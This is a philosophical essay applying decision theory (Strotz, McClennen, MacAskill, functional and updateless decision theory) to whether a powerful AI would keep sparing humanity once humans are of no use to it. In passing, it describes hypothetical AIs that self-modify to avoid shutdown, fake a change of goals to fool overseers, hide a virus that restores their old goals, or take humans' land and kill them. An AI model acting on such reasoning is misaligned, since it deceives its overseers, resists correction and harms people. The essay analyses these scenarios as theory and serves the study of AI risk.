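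Strotz showed that such a person is sure to confirm her earlier plans only if she discounts the future at a constant rate, such as 20% for each further day. The relative weights she gives any two future dates then stay the same as those dates approach.

The AI's plan breaks down because it gets new evidence, not because of its attitude to time. If the payer predicts perfectly, then before the AI learns whether preserving humanity is useful, "always preserve" is worth 21 and "preserve only if useful" is worth 19. But an updating AI will want to abandon the better policy as soon as it learns that preserving humanity isn't useful.

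An agent in this position can fail to notice the problem. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift, and later writers call this naive or myopic choice. A naive AI adopts "always preserve", expects 21, and then drops the policy on learning that humans are useless. Since the payer foresaw this, the AI would not have got the reward in the other branch, so its prospects were worth only 19. It may also have wasted resources on preparations, such as machinery designed to work around human settlements permanently.

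A sophisticated agent foresees that it will change its mind and plans accordingly. In Strotz's words, the task is to find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". A sophisticated AI rules out "always preserve" because it knows it wouldn't follow through, and settles for "preserve only if useful". It treats humans just as the naive AI does, but it correctly predicts what it will get and knows that it could gain 2 by finding a way to bind itself.

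A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then keeps to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the chapter *Connections* (McClennen, 1990), he credits Strotz with the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice, and describes resolute choice as meant for agents whose way of evaluating gambles doesn't fit standard expected utility theory, like the people in Allais's example. The AI here does maximise expected utility, and its plan is unstable because somebody predicts it, so McClennen's case for resoluteness doesn't automatically carry over.

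One of his arguments does apply neatly. *The feasibility of resolute choice*, another chapter of the book, describes a sophisticated agent who pays an entrepreneur a modest fee for a service, even though he would do better in every case by doing it himself for free. Suppose an outside enforcer will hold the AI to "always preserve" for a fee of 1. The sophisticated AI accepts, because it expects 20 with the enforcer and 19 without. It ends up with 124 if humans are useful and −6 if they are useless. A resolute AI treats humans the same way without paying the fee, so it ends up with 125 or −5.

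Gauthier reached a similar position from moral philosophy. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contrasts a straightforward maximiser, who always takes the action that is best for her, with a constrained maximiser, who is disposed to keep to fair cooperative arrangements with others who will do the same. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains the constrained maximiser's advantage. If people can see what sort of agent they are dealing with, they will leave the straightforward maximiser out of arrangements that would have benefited her. The constrained maximiser gains less from each arrangement but takes part in more of them. She will even cooperate in the last round of a repeated game, when cooperating can't affect later rounds, as long as she expects the other player to be like her.

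According to McClennen, calling a resolute agent constrained is a little misleading. When she chooses, her preferences among the available actions already take account of the plan, so she isn't overriding them. She would rank the outcomes the other way only if she considered them apart from the plan. Similarly, an AI that learned that sparing humans no longer pays would really prefer to keep sparing them, though it would still agree that having their land would be better for it.

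Gauthier and McClennen both think it rational to drink the toxin, given that it was worth planning to. Mele (1996) criticised both of them in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, and whether they are right is part of a larger dispute about keeping plans that are disadvantageous to carry out. But the toxin drinker ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which she prefers to having neither, so even her later self can be glad that she is resolute. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, she has received something in return for keeping her plan. A resolute AI that finds humans useless gets −5, while an AI that was never resolute gets 0 in the same branch. The argument that resoluteness benefits both the earlier and later selves therefore supports drinking the toxin, but not sparing useless humans.

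### Binding itself in time

In Kavka's puzzle, the woman's son suggests that she arrange for her fortune to go to her least favourite political party, or for a hitman to kill her, if she doesn't drink. Either arrangement would work because it would still give her a reason to drink in the afternoon. Her daughter, a lawyer, then finds that the contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist.

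An AI may face no such ban, and may be able to act as its own hypnotist by editing its program. In the example, a sophisticated AI should be willing to give up as much as 2 for a precommitment to "always preserve". People do this on a small scale. Strotz had his university spread his salary over twelve months instead of nine, and so gave up the interest he could have earned.

Whether a causal AI binds itself depends on when the payer examines it. Suppose the AI can rewrite itself at nine, before it learns whether humans are useful. If the payer will examine it at ten, the rewrite can affect what the payer finds. Becoming an AI that always preserves humanity raises its expected value from 19 to 21, so it makes the change. If the payer examined it at eight and won't look again, the AI regards the prediction as beyond its influence. It counts only the expected loss from sparing useless humans,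 $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, and doesn't make the change. This is so even if the payer is a perfect predictor who could have foreseen the rewrite.

Decision theorists call the agent that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would design to replace itself "son of CDT". In Newcomb's problem, this successor takes one box if the predictor studied it after the rewrite, and two boxes if she studied only its predecessor. Self-modification changes only how the agent responds to predictions that the rewrite can still influence, so it does not make a CDT agent updateless.

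An evidential AI has a different deadline. While it doesn't know whether humans are useful, it can treat rewriting itself at nine as good evidence about the prediction the payer made at eight, so it compares 21 with 19 and rewrites itself. Once it learns that humans are useless, it knows it won't get the reward, and rewriting itself can no longer be evidence that it will. The causal AI also loses its reason to rewrite itself at that point, so both have to do it before they learn that humans are useless. For this reason David Matolcsi, who has proposed using simulations to protect humanity, wants an AI to bind itself before it grows wiser.

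Even partial bad news can stop an updating AI from binding itself if it arrives first, because the AI decides whether to rewrite itself using its current beliefs. If its probability that humans are useful has already fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, binding itself has an expected gain of $0.1 \times 30 = 3$ and an expected loss of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, so it will decline. An updateless AI whose prior is still 0.2 will keep the policy. An updating AI that learns about the world faster than it learns to modify itself safely might never find binding worthwhile.

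Another obstacle is that binding oneself means giving up options. Strotz thought people don't precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and will give something up to keep their choices open. The AI may not know how much it will lose by sparing useless humans. If the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 15, an AI that commits unconditionally loses $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ in expectation and gains only 6. It would rather commit with an exit clause for the case where the loss is 15, which would reduce its expected loss to 2. But the payer might not reward that commitment, since humans would then survive only half the time in the branch where they are useless.

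### An AI that changes what it wants

An AI could bind itself by changing its goals instead of its way of making decisions. Miller and colleagues explore this in the 2020 paper, beginning with a story about an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers grow nervous and may switch it off. The AI considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they would probably work this out. So it changes its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way, because it would make none if it were switched off. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing, and rewrites its code so that people can see its goals more easily.

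According to the paper, changing its goals makes sense for the AI only if it expects to do better by its old goals as a result. Normally, the AI has to care how other agents will treat it, and they have to be able to observe its goals at least in part. Behaving well while keeping the old goals wouldn't have the same effect, because the programmers are worried about what the AI will do when it no longer needs them. To observe its goals, they would have to be able to inspect its code or trust a program that inspected it for them.

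Blackmail gives the AI another reason to change itself. If someone can extract concessions by threatening to destroy its paperclips, the AI may do better to give itself an enormous penalty for giving in, and to make sure that potential blackmailers know about it. The *Dynamic Choice* entry retells a similar story of Parfit's, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber leaves. Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define, since a tough negotiator and a shopkeeper who insists on being paid are both withholding something until they get what they ask. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly might refuse a good offer of a reward for sparing humanity.

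At the end of the story, the AI becomes far more powerful than humanity. If it still had its original goals, it would now turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It could change its goals back, but it would judge that change by its current goals, under which killing everyone would be terrible. Its reason to keep the new goals therefore doesn't depend on the programmers' trust, as its reason to adopt them did.

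This is the clearest way in which an updating agent could go on preserving humanity after learning that humans are useless and that nobody will reward it. It can take both facts into account, work out what is best from now on, and still spare them, provided the new goal is strong enough. In the running example, an AI that gives itself a penalty of 6 for not preserving humanity will spare useless humans if it has to give up 5 to do so, but not if it has to give up 7.

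Miller and colleagues also describe ways the change might fail. The AI would do even better by its old goals if it could fool everyone into thinking it had changed, or if it changed but hid a virus near its code that would later restore the old goals. In the story, the AI suspects that its past self hid such a virus and spends considerable resources searching for it. Its goals might also drift through later bargains. A paperclip maximiser might agree to care equally about thumbtacks in order to win an ally. The two might then meet a powerful thumbtack-lover that hates paperclips and threatens them with war unless they adopt its goals. By their new mixed goals, giving in could be worth it for the extra thumbtacks, so an AI that started out wanting as many paperclips as possible could end up wanting none. The paper suggests guarding against this by building in a strong aversion to any later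 change that would be worse by the original goals. Other agents would trust the AI less if this aversion made its promises easier to erase.

The paper makes a theoretical argument and doesn't test it on any actual system. The argument applies only to an AI that needs other agents' goodwill for some time. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI would probably leave its goals unchanged if it quickly became the most powerful agent around.

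### Four agents that hear the same news

So an AI might respond in several ways to learning that humans are useless, depending on how it makes decisions and what it did beforehand.

| Agent | Response to the news | What keeps the policy in force | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Stops sparing humans | Only remaining doubt or benefits still to come | The news itself, if it removes both |
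| Updating but precommitted | Spares them | Changed goals, a changed program or an outside enforcer | A hidden way back, a later rewrite, or a cost higher than the penalty |
| Resolute | Spares them if its plan covered this case | The plan it adopted | Never having adopted the plan, or ceasing to be resolute |
| Updateless | Spares them if the binding condition holds | The policy's value by its prior | A reward too small, a payer too inaccurate, or a prior too pessimistic for the condition to hold |

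The last three can behave alike, but they can also act differently if the story changes slightly. Suppose the AI first hears about the payer when it learns that humans are useless, just as the victim of counterfactual mugging first hears about the game after the coin toss. The precommitted AI had no occasion to bind itself to this policy, so it will spare humans only if an earlier rewrite happened to cover the case. The resolute AI has no earlier plan to keep, although some versions of resolute choice also count the plan it would have made if it had considered the matter. The updateless AI needs neither a rewrite nor an earlier plan to spare humans, provided that its prior allowed for such a payer.

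Suppose the AI expected a payer from the start, then discovers that none ever existed in any branch. An AI that has come to value human survival keeps sparing humans, because it no longer does so for the reward. A resolute AI keeps sparing them if its plan made no exception for this discovery. What an updateless AI does depends on what a payer would have rewarded. If the payer would have required the AI to spare humans even after discovering that there was no payer, the AI may still have to spare them. If the payer would have cared only about what the AI did when it found humans useless, the AI's best policy allows it to stop.

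## Is it rational to keep a policy known to be costly?

Suppose the AI adopted "always preserve" because a perfect predictor would reward that policy with 30 if humans turned out to be useful. The AI then learns for certain that they are useless. Its goals and program haven't changed, and sparing humans will bring it no later benefit. Before the news, "always preserve" was worth 21 and "preserve only if useful" was worth 19. Now the first is worth −5 and the second is worth 0. An updateless AI would still spare humans and accept the loss, while an updating AI would not. Philosophers disagree about which of them is making a mistake.

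### Which agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory mainly by how well its followers do. They accept that their ideal agent will sometimes end up "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations", because it also considers worlds where it would have observed something else. Levinstein and Soares defended the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), partly with new cases in which they think causal and evidential agents choose badly.

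To apply their standard to the AI, we can imagine that there are 1,000 AIs, each with its own population of humans, and that the humans are useful to 200 of them. If all the AIs always preserve their humans, those 200 get 125 each and the other 800 lose 5 each, for a total of 21,000. If they all preserve only useful humans, the 200 get 95 each and the rest get nothing, for a total of 19,000. Always preserving does better overall, although 800 of the AIs would have been better off stopping.

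Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that which agents do best depends on how we compare them. If we compare only AIs that have just found humans useless, the ones that stop preserving humanity always do better. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how its dispositions affect the situations it will face, but he doesn't think this settles which choices are rational. He would rather compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and he expects selfish agents that follow causal decision theory to do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

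The total for 1,000 AIs may also make the policy look better than it is. Humans are probably about equally useful to every very powerful AI in the same world. If so, the AIs would all gain or all lose together, rather than 200 gaining enough to make up for the losses of the other 800. The figure of 21 is then an average over ways the world might have been, and an AI that knows how the world is may have no reason to care about that average.

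One of Schwarz's cases illustrates the scoring problem. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and made it using functional decision theory. If that theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows the theory, he has children. A causal agent in his position reasons that he already exists, so he has no children and is happier. A reader replied that functional agents are at least more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he couldn't see a meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

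Agents of any kind can also do badly if somebody dislikes them. Schwarz imagines a person who offers poor options to functional agents and excellent ones to causal agents. Defenders call such problems unfair because the payoffs depend on which theory the agent uses, not just on what it does or would do. But it is hard to separate fair problems from unfair ones without favouring one side. In a 2022 post, Schwarz described Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people it believes are disposed to take two boxes. He thinks this is completely analogous to the ordinary Newcomb case, in which the demon rewards those it believes are disposed to take one.

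Demski partly answers the charge of unfairness. Game theorists represent a one-player game as a tree of chance events and choices, in which the player must choose the same way at points she can't tell apart. Payoffs in such a tree can't depend on the name of the player's theory, so the tree can't represent an unfair problem. It can represent the AI's problem if the payer makes the prediction by running the AI and telling it that humans are useless. "Always preserve" is then the best strategy as judged from the start of the tree. Demski's argument therefore shows that the AI's problem is fair, but it doesn't give an updating agent a reason to judge from the start.

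### A bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill attacked that way of judging in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposed a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle.

His example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and anyone who takes that box will slowly burn to death. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box the agent would take. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise she left it empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take the right box. The agent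 is the last person in the universe and nobody will predict the agent again, so there is no reputation to protect. According to MacAskill, a functional agent takes the left box and burns.

A policy of taking the right box always loses $100. A policy of taking the left box has an expected loss of only $10^{-24} \times B$, where $B$ is how bad burning to death is in dollars. The left-box policy is better ex ante unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. But for a person who already sees the bomb, the risk is no longer tiny.

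The AI violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the same way if it accepts −5 when it could have 0. Objecting that a sensible agent is never completely certain wouldn't help much, since MacAskill notes that one could write a similar principle for nearly certain agents.

One commenter under MacAskill's post asked what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, the predictor learned only what she does when there is no bomb. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left holds a bomb, so an updateless agent survives. Such a predictor is like a payer who checks only how the AI treats useful humans. MacAskill's example is a problem for updateless agents only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

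In that version, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. The commenter observed that a selfish person would still take the right box, because she would lose her life if she is real and has nothing to lose if she is a simulation about to end. An updateless agent can't reason like this, since its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and doesn't mark anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this was a real difficulty for humans, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way, but saw no reason to build an AI that does.

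In his reply, Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now complains that the bet looks irrational. He thinks we should use the predictor's error rate to judge the choice, because it is part of the problem. He also thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do over that whole process.

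But the person facing the bomb still has a choice, unlike the gambler, who can't take back her bet. That person is more like the selective lottery seller's customer, who can still refuse a ticket she knows has lost. Demski has to say that the way the seller picks his customers gives her a reason to buy the ticket anyway, which MacAskill denies.

MacAskill also argues that judging by the prior gives silly results in everyday life. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He says avocado is still the better choice by his prior. Demski convincingly replies that the prior ranks policies, and that "take whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "take avocado whatever happens". By the same reasoning, "preserve only if useful" is the AI's best policy when nobody is predicting what it will do, so the objection doesn't apply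 to the hard case, in which someone is.

The AI's position is harder to defend than the bomb victim's in one respect, because its defenders can't say that agents with its policy rarely end up in its situation. People who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, and with a perfect predictor they never would. Schwarz's blackmail case is similar. Donald has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and Stormy will keep quiet for $1. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since Donald is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Functional agents refuse anyway, because blackmailers seldom bother people who would refuse.

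Defenders can't say that to the AI. Its policy has no effect on whether humans are useful, so it has an 80% chance of finding them useless under any policy. A more accurate payer makes the reward more reliable but doesn't make the loss less likely. A defender must therefore tell the AI that a 20% chance of gaining 30 was worth an 80% chance of losing 5, and that this is still a reason to preserve humans after it knows it has lost.

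A more recent defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), relies on the link between the agent's choice and the prediction. It compares them to a calculator's answer to 34 + 42 and a person's prediction of that answer, which both depend on the addition function. This explains well why the payer's prediction matches what the AI does, but not why the AI should still want a reward in a branch it knows isn't actual, which is the claim that updating agents reject.

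### What the AI would have bound itself to do

Before the news, the updating AI would have given up as much as 2 to bind itself to "always preserve". If it never had the chance, it is unclear whether it should now act as if it had bound itself.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne considered a similar question in 2004, using a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on, and offers them to her one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, which is a loss of 10 to her. She gains a little by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so if she thinks her choices don't influence one another, she takes them all. She ends up with $1 - 10 = -9$, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece.

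The three philosophers, who are causal decision theorists, conclude that Eve has done nothing irrational. She lacks the ability to bind herself, for example to take the first million pieces and no more. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Each adviser is sure that he can't influence the others, so each is right to recommend taking his piece. The philosophers reject the idea that Eve's choices could be irrational as a series even though each is rational by itself. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that a rule about the whole series would give someone making one of those decisions no reason to choose differently.

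If they are right, an AI that stops sparing humans because it couldn't bind itself has made no mistake either. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disagrees. An agent that can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in this one. The excuse would work if no agent could avoid disaster without binding itself, but an agent can do so by following what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory. This amounts to doing whatever it would have bound itself to do, as judged by its initial probabilities and utilities. The agent needs no special willpower, and it needn't have made a plan or had an earlier opportunity to commit itself. An AI that follows the theory keeps sparing useless humans even if it never considered binding itself.

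Meacham also thinks it counts in favour of a decision theory if it recommends that its followers keep following it. He sets aside agents that expect to change their goals, lose information or make mistakes in following the theory. Even then, causal and evidential decision theory sometimes recommend adopting a different rule. The AI's case is an example, because before the news an updating AI would rather be replaced by an updateless one. Demski sees self-recommendation as one of the main attractions of functional decision theory. Functional agents would choose to keep the theory, and causal and evidential agents would often choose to use it for their later decisions.

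The argument is weaker once the AI learns that humans are useless. An updating AI then expects 0 from its own way of choosing and −5 from the updateless way, so it no longer has a reason to be replaced by an updateless AI. An updateless AI has no reason to switch either, because it still counts the branch in which it would have been rewarded. The instability that counted against updating therefore exists only from the point of view the AI had before it learned this.

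Several people asked Meacham why an agent should go by its initial probabilities when it has better ones. He replied that this objection begs the question if it assumes that a reasonable agent maximises expected utility by its current beliefs. That is fair, but he prefers the cohesive theory because it gives intuitively correct answers in more cases. It does so in Eve's case, since without it she ends up worse off in the only world there is, as she knew she would, and will regret it. An AI that stops sparing useless humans ends up with 0 instead of −5 and has nothing to regret, so the intuition that supports his theory in Eve's case doesn't support sparing humans.

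Meacham accepts that his cohesive theory also has strange results. He imagines an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory implies that she should go.

### One question or two?

MacAskill thinks the two sides may be answering different questions, because the standard that makes an act rational may differ from the habits an agent should have. Similarly, whoever gives checkmate wins at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else. It may then be best to be a person who cooperates, even though cooperating on a particular occasion is irrational. On this view, functional decision theorists have useful things to say about what sort of agent to become,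 but they are wrong about which acts are rational.

This view gives the AI the same answer as causal decision theory, even though it sounds like a compromise. The AI has to choose an act, and the best act is to stop sparing humans. If it became committed to preserving them earlier, it will still spare them, and MacAskill would call this an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. If it didn't, it has no reason to start. Asking which disposition is best doesn't help, because by the AI's present beliefs, the best disposition to have from now on is not to spare useless humans. The disposition to spare them is best only if the AI judges by its earlier beliefs, and the dispute was about whether it should do that.

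Demski rejects the truce for another reason in *Coherent Care*. He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, as the parts of an animal's body do. He thinks good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. An agent is in conflict with itself if it would give something up to stop its later self from following the advice that self will get.

One option he considers for making this precise is to require that no other policy be better from the standpoint of one of the agent's decisions without being worse from the standpoint of another. "Always preserve" and "preserve only if useful" both pass this test, so it doesn't settle what the AI should do. The first is better from the standpoint of the AI that finds humans useful (125 to 95), and the second is better from the standpoint of the AI that finds them useless (0 to −5).

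Demski suggests that the answer may depend on what the agent cares about. An agent might care only about how things go in the real world. It could then treat which branch is real as part of what it values, and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being irrational. By the same reasoning, an AI that cares only about the real world could stop sparing useless humans, while one that cares about all the branches would continue. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this idea out.

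A proposal published on LessWrong in July 2026 tries to settle the argument by treating functional and updateless decision theory as theories of commitment. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance is sometimes a good idea, so an agent could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It would then act much like an agent that follows functional decision theory. It could admit that taking the box with the bomb is irrational and still take it, out of loyalty to its past self.

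This makes the behaviour easier to understand, and it may accurately describe what an AI would be doing if it rewrote itself. But it can't help an AI that didn't make the commitment before learning that humans are useless, because by then it no longer has a reason to commit. The proposal also assumes that an agent can commit itself just by resolving to, which Kavka's toxin puzzle makes doubtful. One critic objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" before anybody has ruled out a better account of rationality under which keeping the commitment is rational.

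Dai, who started updateless decision theory, has become less sure of it. In 2023 he wrote that its supporters might have interested more philosophers if they had presented it as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. He no longer knew whether it was on the right track. The first problem on his list was that an agent whose values refer to itself, such as wanting *this* agent to do well, will want to change those values when it reflects on them. Updateless decision theory avoids this problem only by assuming that agents don't have such values. Caring about the *actual* world may raise a similar problem, since which world counts as actual depends on the branch the agent is in. Before learning that preserving humanity no longer serves its goals, an AI with this concern would want its later self to keep the policy, but afterwards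 it would not.

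## Which earlier beliefs fix the policy, and can discoveries reopen it?

An updateless AI that has found humans useless still goes by its prior, so how it treats them depends on which of its past beliefs count as the prior. In the running example, a perfect predictor pays 30 in the branch where humans are useful, and sparing useless humans costs 5. An AI whose prior gives humans a 0.2 chance of being useful keeps sparing them, and one whose prior is 0.1 doesn't. But a single AI could easily hold both beliefs at different times, for example if it studies humans in stages and lowers its estimate of that chance at each stage.

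| Stage | Probability that humans are useful | Expected gain from "always preserve" | Expected loss | Does the policy bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on | 0.5 | 15 | 2.5 | Yes |
| After a first survey | 0.2 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| After a second survey | 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | No |
| After the final result | 0 | 0 | 5 | No |

The humans, the payer and the AI's goals are the same in every row. If the AI judges its policy by its beliefs in either of the first two rows, it has to keep sparing humans after the final result, but if it uses its beliefs in the third row, it can stop.

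*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses "time 0" for the moment from whose point of view an agent decides to become updateless. If the AI becomes updateless only after the final result, the policy never binds it, because by then it gives no weight to the branch with the reward.

An earlier time 0 isn't always better for humans, either. An AI might start out thinking there is a 5% chance that humans are useful, raise this to 20% after working with some good engineers, and then learn that they are useless after all. It would be bound to preserve humanity if time 0 came when its estimate was 20%, but not if time 0 came at the start.

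### How far back should the agent go?

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the earlier moment that matters is clearly the one in the desert, when the man knew about the deal and needed the lift. *Can you control the past?* points out that he would gladly have strapped on a bomb there that would blow off his arm in the city unless he paid, and asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. An AI that learned about humans, payers and decision theory bit by bit may never have had a moment that so clearly should decide its policy.

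Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) argues against the idea that an AI would share the universe with humans merely because it reasoned in an updateless or functional way. Commenters on the post discussed this problem. One said their remaining hope was that a fully worked-out updateless theory would tell the AI to go all the way back to a point where it doesn't know which agent it is, but added that this might be crazy.

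It is easy to see why the idea appeals to humans. Suppose that at this point the AI thinks it is equally likely to turn out to be the AI or one of the humans, and that a human would value survival at 100 on the scale on which the AI would lose 5 by sparing them. The policy "if I turn out to be the AI, spare the humans" is then worth

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 5 = 47.5,$$

and it needs no payer. It does need some way of measuring a human's interests and the AI's on the same scale, and updateless decision theory doesn't provide one.

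Being ignorant only of its own goals would give the AI much less reason to spare humans. Suppose it knows that it is the AI, but not whether it will want paperclips or human welfare. It can plan to spare humans if it turns out to want human welfare and to use their land if it turns out to want paperclips. This plan serves either goal, so the AI has no reason to spare humans in the paperclip case unless what happens in one case depends on what it does in the other.

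Another commenter replied that an AI would probably think about becoming updateless only after it knew what it valued. The commenter saw no incentive for the AI to ignore that knowledge, since doing so could only set back its own goals. The same commenter also doubted that an agent's guesses about what it might value, made while ignoring what it does value, would match the values that other agents have. The first commenter agreed that the scenario was unlikely and said only that it was the most plausible way for updateless decision theory to lead to good outcomes for humans.

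The reply seems right about an AI that chooses its own time 0. The hope would still be justified only if the correct theory of rationality required every agent to start from that point, regardless of what it wants. Nobody in the exchange argued for that requirement.

The first commenter also quoted a passage that the page credits only to "Paul", presumably the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Paul has no doubt that he should judge decisions from something like his state of knowledge in 2012, because anyone who can commit to acting in an updateless way from now on should do so. He is unsure whether to go back further, and he considers four earlier states without saying where to stop: his knowledge in 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments; a tidied-up version of the first coherent beliefs he ever had; a state where he is mostly ignorant of his own values; and "a state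 where I'm ignorant about basic arithmetic facts".

### The trouble with a very early prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024; UDT is updateless decision theory) gives a reason not to choose a policy using an agent's very earliest beliefs. An agent that knows almost nothing needs a broad prior, which gives weight to many strange worlds, because otherwise it couldn't learn which world it is in. If the agent is updateless, those worlds keep influencing its choices even after it learns that it isn't in them.

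In Demski's Lizard World example, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who greatly reward anyone whose policy agrees with what an updating agent would do. The agent finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100 after the coin lands tails. Textbook updateless agents pay, but if the lizards' reward is bigger than Omega's, this one refuses because it is still trying to please the lizards, even though it has seen that it is on Earth.

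A much smaller probability could change the AI's policy of preserving humanity. In the running example, "always preserve" beats "preserve only if useful" by 21 to 19. Suppose the AI's first beliefs also included a 1% chance of a world whose rulers would give 250 to any AI that stopped sparing creatures it had no use for. Switching to "preserve only if useful" would then gain $0.01 \times 250 = 2.5$ in expectation and lose only $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, so it would be the AI's best policy, even if the AI found out long ago that there are no such rulers. An equally odd world could instead make sparing humans the better policy. The earlier the beliefs the AI uses to choose its policy, the more its treatment of humans depends on possibilities like these, which nobody studying its present beliefs would think of checking.

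Even a sensible prior can lead to trouble if the agent never stops using it. Demski imagines that a coin lands tails and Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of that same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have paid after tails. The expected gain from paying is the same each week under that prior, so an agent that pays once should pay forever. Demski expects readers who would happily pay in the first few weeks to feel foolish by the hundredth.

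The AI's position would be similar. Every year it gives up the land and energy that humans use, and it has already learned from a single finding that nobody will ever compensate it. If the reward in the other branch also accumulates every year, the comparison between that reward and what the AI gives up never changes, so an updateless AI will still be sparing humans after a million years.

To avoid this, Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At each time $t$, the agent follows the policy that is best by the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time $f(t)$, and $f(t)$ increases without limit. The agent can ignore a piece of evidence for a while, but not forever. Suppose that in year $t$ the AI uses the beliefs it had in year $t/2$. It thinks humans have a 0.2 chance of being useful until year 100, when it learns that they aren't. It would then go on sparing them until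 year 200.

A payer who rewarded the AI for each year it would have spared useless humans could still make a deal with an AI like this, and would reward it for a hundred years. A payer who wanted humans to survive permanently would foresee the end of the policy and give no reward. The AI would then have spared humans at a loss for a century without being the sort of AI that gets rewarded in the other branch. Demski says he is not necessarily endorsing Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality. He uses it mainly to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad.

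He also mentions an idea from Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which the branches bargain instead of each getting a fixed weight. A branch might agree to lose $100 once so that another could gain $10,000, but refuse to do so every week. This might limit how much the AI could lose by preserving useless humans. But Demski notes that the branch that pays Omega gets nothing from the deal, so it has no motive to bargain unless the deal is part of a larger one. Likewise, the branch in which the AI finds humans useless has no reason to agree to lose 5 unless another branch gives something up for it.

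### Learning more makes it harder to stand firm

If very early beliefs are a poor basis for a policy, the AI could learn more before it becomes updateless. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on the problem, argues that waiting also has a drawback. The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can adapt to its situation, but the less it can influence others by being predictable.

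He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. Suppose you adopt the seemingly sensible plan of watching the other driver and going straight only if she swerves. If she knows your plan, she will go straight and you will have to swerve. If you had committed to going straight whatever she did, she might have swerved instead.

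You can lose this advantage without even looking at her, because predicting what she will probably do is a rough way of simulating her. If you conclude that she is stubborn, you will want to swerve, and if she can foresee this, she has a good reason to be stubborn. You may therefore be tempted to commit to going straight before you think about her at all. If both drivers do this, they crash. People who study this problem call it a commitment race.

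Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents can use evidence and have no reason to fear it. Soto agreed, but said the problem remains because the agent must still use its earlier beliefs to decide which of its actions should depend on which facts. Letting an action depend on a fact can help the agent or let others exploit it, and an ignorant agent is badly placed to predict which will happen.

Soto thinks that letting the agent learn everything first and choose afterwards which facts to use only moves the problem to that choice. If the choice depends on everything the agent has learned, others can still influence its behaviour through what it learns, and otherwise the agent makes the choice in ignorance.

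In a related exchange, one writer suggested that an agent could get the benefits of both methods by updating in some decisions and keeping to its original policy in others. The other replied that an agent can't do both in any single decision. An AI may face the decision about preserving humanity only once, because if it updates and kills everyone, it can't keep to the policy next time.

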